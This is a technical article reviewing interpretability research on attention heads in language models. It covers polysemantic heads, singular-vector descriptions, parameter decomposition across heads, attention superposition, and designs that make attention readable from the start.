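Luger and colleagues conclude that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. This conclusion depends on how superposition is defined. They use the word for any case in which neurons must combine to make a meaning clear. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves it for networks that represent more features than they have neurons, or more than the number or size of their heads allows. By that definition, even a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, such as when the features are perpendicular to one another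 but don't line up with single neurons. Under either definition, a later layer would have to read several neurons to tell such features apart.

The line-width head's three jobs also happen at different kinds of destination token. A token can't be both a newline and the end of a year, so the head rarely has to divide its attention between jobs at the same position.

Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether other heads share these jobs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that one function may be spread across several heads while one head takes part in several computations, and that the two are hard to separate in language models. In the clearest case, a polysemantic head would split into a few simpler ones, but these might still be complicated because one job can need many directions. For instance, a head that copies whatever it reads has to write a different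 vector for each token. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for a division between attention behaviours that move one direction and those that move many, but found a continuous range.

### A description for each direction

The singular value decomposition, which ACC uses to split W_QK into pairs of query and key directions, offers another way to divide a head. It can do the same for W_OV:

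W_OV = Σ_k ω_k o_k v_kᵀ,

where v_k is a direction that the head reads at the source, o_k is the direction that it writes at the destination, and ω_k is the strength of the pair.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (September 2026), Cho, Yang and colleagues used this to give each head several descriptions instead of one name. They took the three strongest directions of each kind in every head of Llama 3.2-1B and treated both signs of each direction as possible features. For each possible feature, they searched five million tokens of text and had a language model describe the 16 examples that activated it most. They then tested whether the description was enough to pick out 8 activating examples from a set of 28.

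These are some of the results for head 25 in layer 11:

| Direction | Description | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Query 2 | festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| Key 2 | months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| Value 2, reversed | pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |
| Query 1 | "from" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| Key 1 | "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations such as NY | 0.67 |

Cho and colleagues report that random guessing would score 0.143. In one text, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", which would let it mark the pumpkin as a Halloween decoration rather than a vegetable. This attention weakened when the researchers set the strength of the second query-key pair to zero. Someone who had seen only such texts might have called this a Halloween head and missed the directions that respond to places.

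Cho and colleagues don't treat high scores as proof that a direction is meaningful, because language models can also write plausible descriptions of random directions. Removing a pair and seeing the expected change is better evidence. Many directions scored zero, perhaps because their function is too abstract to describe from example texts.

Choosing these directions has some theoretical support. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attention head. The head had to attend when one particular feature was present at the destination and another at the source. After training, W_QK had a single large singular value, and its two directions matched those features. They proved that the match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the directions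 shift to correct for overlaps between features.

In a larger version, the head had to match 20 pairs of features, and all of them lined up with singular directions. Each pair had a different target strength, from 26 down to 7. If two pairs had equal strength, the decomposition could return any rotated mixture of them. Singular directions are also perpendicular, so they can't all match features that overlap. Training the small models removed this problem by making the relevant features nearly perpendicular, but features in a large model may overlap more.

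Even when the directions are meaningful, we can't count a head's jobs by counting its directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) divides GPT-2's name mover head 9.6 in this way and describes one direction that separates people from actions, one that responds to prominent entities and one associated with the start of a sequence. The paper treats these as independent computations, but all three help to identify the indirect object, so they could equally be parts of a single job.

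## Previous-token behaviour spread over several heads

The line-width head combines several behaviours. A single behaviour can also be spread over several heads, in which case a description of any one head leaves part of it out. Bushnaq and colleagues reported such a case in April 2026, in a project led by the interpretability company Goodfire. They split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces that could span several heads. The model has four layers with six heads each and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding and unembedding.

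### Splitting weights into pieces

We can write any weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Piece c measures how strongly its input points in the direction v_c and outputs u_c scaled by that amount. The singular value decomposition is one way to split a matrix into such pieces, but there are infinitely many others. For example, the identity matrix (1 0; 0 1) is the sum of (1 0; 0 0) and (0 0; 0 1), and also of ½(1 1; 1 1) and ½(1 −1; −1 1). The weights alone don't show which split matches the steps of the model's computation.

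The Goodfire method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces on any one input. A second network uses the model's activations to assign each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a factor between g and 1, so less important pieces can be reduced further, and measures how much the model's output changes. Some factors are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage pieces that are active on many inputs.

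Researchers should therefore be able to remove any combination of the unneeded pieces without changing the output, which is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3, so both count as needed.

The rule also excludes a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has zero importance on every other text. Running the model with only the important piece would match the output perfectly, but switching on the pieces for other texts would ruin the match.

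Bushnaq and colleagues show on one prompt that a few pieces of a model can reproduce a prediction while leaving out much of how the model makes it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest pieces that could preserve this prediction. When everything else was removed at once, six pieces were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. But an adversary that could restore some of the removed pieces pushed it below 0.0005. When the search included an adversary, it kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could lower the probability only to 0.443.

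The decomposition of the whole model has 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use. The model needs an average of 205 pieces at each token position. With all pieces switched on, its loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces of non-zero importance, the loss is 2.94, which the original reached after about 12% of its training.

The pieces only partly meet the any-combination requirement, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination, and 25.3 when it had 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny side effects of pieces that hardly matter, but they think the method could do much better.

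### One pair of pieces in several heads

The model's second layer contains a previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly.

The layer stacks the query matrices of its six heads into one large matrix, and its key matrices into another. A query piece therefore reads one direction v_Q from the stream and writes a vector u_Q that has a separate slice for each head. The model uses rotary position encoding, so a query piece and a key piece together add this amount to the attention score in head h:

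(v_Q · x_i) × (u_Q^h · R^{j−i} u_K^h) × (v_K · x_j).

The first and last factors depend on the stream at the two positions and are the same for every head. The middle factor depends on the head and on the distance between the positions.

In this layer, the query piece and the key piece with the largest weights are also the ones active most often, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In several heads, their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, so the pair favours recent tokens almost regardless of the text. This resembles the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues constructed.

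Take three heads that would attend equally to three positions without this pair. The pair raises the score of the previous token by a different amount in each:

| | Added to the previous token's score | Weight on the previous token | Weight without the query piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 0.965 | 0.333 |
| Head B | 2 | 0.787 | 0.333 |
| Head C | 1 | 0.576 | 0.333 |

Removing head A would leave the attention of heads B and C unchanged, but removing the query piece affects all three.

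Bushnaq and colleagues saw this effect in the real model. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece in the layer made no distinguishable difference. On individual prompts, subtracting only this query-key pair's contribution also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

The heads appear to move largely different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that W_OV reads and writes in five of the heads, leaving out a sixth that showed little previous-token behaviour. They gave more weight to directions in which the data varies. The directions the five heads read overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the directions they wrote overlapped about as much or slightly more. The researchers call these effects weak. They suggest that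 several heads can together read more from the previous token than one head could. Each head can read at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so five could read up to 640, and their sum could come closer than a single head to the full-rank tap of a convolution.

The removal experiment shows that attention to recent tokens in several heads depends on one query piece, but not that those heads jointly perform a computation that none performs alone. VPD allows every piece to span all heads, and its penalty on important pieces is lower for one shared piece than for several separate ones. If five previous-token heads happened to read the same direction of the stream, VPD could represent their queries with a single piece. This interpretation would also fit the fact that the heads move different content. The experiment also measured attention rather than predictions, so it doesn't show how much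 the model relies on each head.

The princess prompt shows how previous-token attention can affect a prediction. In the last layer, a value piece and an output piece carry information about a female subject from "princess" to "lost". The query and key pieces that direct this attention are active on almost every token. When the researchers removed the output piece, the model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

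### Attention to syntax boundaries

The same query piece in the second layer also interacts with a key piece that is active on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. One head attends to boundaries far back, while two others mostly attend to ones a few tokens back. The model could use this information to close brackets or determine whether a token is inside a quotation, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use it.

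A single piece can contribute to more than one behaviour. The query piece favours recent tokens when paired with one key piece and syntax boundaries when paired with another. Behaviours can also be spread unevenly across heads. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there". This interaction is strongest in one head, weaker in a second, and almost absent in the other four.

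### Distributed behaviour and attention superposition

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish distributed behaviour from attention superposition. They call a behaviour distributed if several heads carry it out. They use "superposition" only when a layer spreads its behaviours over fewer heads than there are behaviours, such as three behaviours over two heads. Five heads that all attend to the previous token would implement a distributed behaviour without superposition.

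We can't tell which of these a layer contains by counting pieces. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces but has only six heads. Each head's queries and keys have 128 entries, so one head could hold many of these pieces in separate directions.

The hypothesis of attention superposition grew out of toy models. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes one that Anthropic researchers trained on skip-trigrams that share a source, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head can't distinguish. They expected a model with more phrases than heads to use superposition, but later found that a simpler model with two heads had learned a conditional rule instead. In January 2024, they described another toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread. That model put five known behaviours into two heads, according to *Towards Understanding the Nature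 of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

For evidence from a language model, Jermyn and colleagues turned to multitoken transcoders in April 2025. These imitate an attention layer using a large set of features. Feature m reads one direction at the source and writes one direction d_m at the destination, and it uses its own fixed mixture of the model's attention patterns to get from one to the other. At position i it adds

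Σ_j (Σ_h w_m^h A^h_ij) f_m(x_j) d_m,

where f_m(x_j) is the feature's activation at the source and w_m^h is the share of head h in the mixture.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, the one-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and more of them attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

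The result shows that single-direction features fit the layer better when they can draw on several heads, but this doesn't mean the layer has more behaviours than heads. Several heads might attend to the previous token, each moving part of the information that one feature represents. A version that limits each feature to one head would then need several features to replace that one, even if previous-token attention were the layer's only behaviour. A mixture of attention patterns is also more flexible than a single pattern because its weights can be negative. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and the researchers did not know what this was for.

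He and colleagues also looked for behaviours spread over heads, using a method that replaces each attention layer with thousands of smaller heads. For each smaller head in Pythia-160M, they counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of its output. About half the smaller heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the remaining eighth from more. In the paper's main text, they put the share spread over several heads at only about 25%, which doesn't match this count. In one example, a smaller head that predicts "you" by induction drew almost equally on two original heads, but both were recognisable induction heads.

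In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including three researchers from the transcoder study, wrote that they suspected some behaviours are spread over several heads but had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They would be convinced by a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but makes sense when a few heads are considered together, or by one hidden in the weak activity of many heads whose strong activity suggests other functions. The heads that predict line breaks don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself. By the same standard, the previous-token behaviour in the Goodfire model doesn't qualify either, because it is recognisable in the strongest head.

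Behaviours may also extend over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained autoencoders on the values of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. A single autoencoder for both layers needed only about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. They took this as significant evidence that the layers share representations, which a method that studies one layer at a time would miss.

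### Possible replacements for the head

If a head can contain several behaviours and a behaviour can involve several heads, researchers need other units. They have tried four main kinds:

| Unit | What it splits | What it leaves whole | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of an attention-output autoencoder | the summed output of a layer's heads, into single directions | attention patterns | inspecting features and adding them to attribution graphs |
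| Feature of a multitoken transcoder | what a layer moves, into single directions with fixed mixtures of heads | the original attention patterns | comparing features that use one head with features that use several |
| Head in low-rank sparse attention | a layer, into thousands of heads that each move one direction | many-dimensional queries and keys, shared by groups of heads | comparing it with autoencoders and looking for known behaviours |
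| Piece in a parameter decomposition | each weight matrix, into rank-one pieces | nothing larger than one direction in and one out, so a behaviour takes several pieces | removing pieces at random and with an adversary |

Kissane and colleagues used attention-output autoencoders to look for polysemantic heads in GPT-2 small. These autoencoders are relatively easy to train because they need only one token position at a time, but their features are visible only at the destination token, and the heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt. Jermyn and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs, which then showed the layer and position where attention had acted. This helped less than they had hoped, because a reader could often have guessed the new features from the original graphs.

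With a multitoken transcoder, researchers can see a feature at both the source and the destination. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Jermyn and colleagues also moved each ordinary autoencoder feature through the head that carried it most, and found the transcoder's features only slightly cleaner. Since the transcoder uses the model's own attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attends where it does.

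Low-rank sparse attention learns new attention patterns. To build it, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 can be active at any token. Each new head reads one direction and writes one direction. Its queries and keys have 64 entries, as in the original model, and it shares them with a group of other heads. Shorter queries and keys made the new heads much worse at imitating the original ones, which suggests that deciding where to attend requires many dimensions.

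He et al. compared how well a language model could describe these heads with how well it could describe the features of an attention-output autoencoder. Of 24 comparisons across layers, the heads did better in six and worse in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. The heads included versions of known types, such as induction, name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

The method also showed how several units in Llama 3.1 8B can jointly identify a number. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about 36 to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

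A replacement that learns new attention patterns may also compute them differently from the original model. When He and colleagues fixed the queries and keys to the original ones, the share of the output that the replacement did not explain rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They concluded that the replacement had learned information absent from the original query and key weights. Most of the new heads were also inactive, and early attempts to find pairs of heads that compose through queries or keys, as in induction, failed.

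Luger and colleagues point out that the first three methods all divide what a head moves into single directions. A head that copies whatever token it reads therefore becomes many units. For example, He and colleagues found separate units for induction on "you", on last names and on Italian text. If copying is one behaviour, it would be simpler to describe it as one unit with many directions, but researchers have little experience interpreting such units.

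Parameter pieces are also rank-one, but they are part of the model's own weights, so a researcher can remove or edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping pieces into larger components, though they rarely used it. It groups only pieces active at the same position, so it could miss an induction head, whose query and key pieces act at different positions.

VPD has also been hard to scale. For the 67-million-parameter model, a language model acting as judge could recognise the inputs that activate a piece about as well as those that activate a transcoder feature. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models, using one weight matrix from each. The judge had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece. For VPD pieces from an MLP matrix in Gemma-2 2B, it was right 20% of the time, no better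 than guessing.

The pieces from Cao and colleagues' method scored 62%, and they also did clearly better than VPD on an attention output matrix in Qwen-3 8B. The method trains pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. It also drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, a requirement that had mixed or negative effects in the researchers' experiments. The resulting pieces are more readable, but there is less assurance that the unneeded ones can be removed this way.

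### Attention that is readable from the start

All four methods try to explain a finished model. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, proposes to change the model before training so that the content its heads move is easier to read. Each value passes through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

v = σ(W_V x).

Each entry of the value then acts as a detector that is 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Because the sigmoid acts on each entry separately, these values have a privileged basis, unlike those of an ordinary head.

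Oskin adds penalties during training because the sigmoid alone doesn't make the detectors readable. One penalty pushes values towards 0, so that a detector responds only in some contexts, and another discourages values near the middle of the range. The first would not work in an ordinary head, because the model could divide all values by ten, multiply W_O by ten and compute the same output. With a sigmoid, the model can lower a value only by making the detector respond less.

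Oskin trained 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters. The designs varied in how many heads had restricted values and in whether each value was a single detector or a logical combination of two. Oskin counted an entry as selective if it varied with context and was close to 0 or 1 on more than half of tokens. With only the first penalty, 44% to 62% of entries were selective, depending on the design, and the share was highest in the deeper layers. One entry responded to words for people, such as "everyone", "users" and "politicians", and another to economic terms such as "businesses" and "taxes". But only about half of the selective entries had a clear meaning.

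Most designs performed about as well as an ordinary model on language benchmarks. The clearest drop was in the model whose heads all used single detectors with only the first penalty. It correctly predicted the last word of 21.4% of passages in one test, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary model. Adding the second penalty raised this to 23.1%. Each design was trained only once, so small differences between them mean little.

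When Oskin also replaced the MLP layers with more readable ones, only 30% to 35% of the value entries remained selective, and most of those in the early layers became constant. Mixing restricted and ordinary heads could also make training fail. Training failed after about 16,000 steps in a model with nine restricted and three ordinary heads per layer, when the ordinary heads in some layers started writing vectors more than 100 times as large as the others. The proposal leaves queries and keys unchanged, so a readable value still doesn't explain why a head attends to its source, and several heads can still share one attention behaviour.
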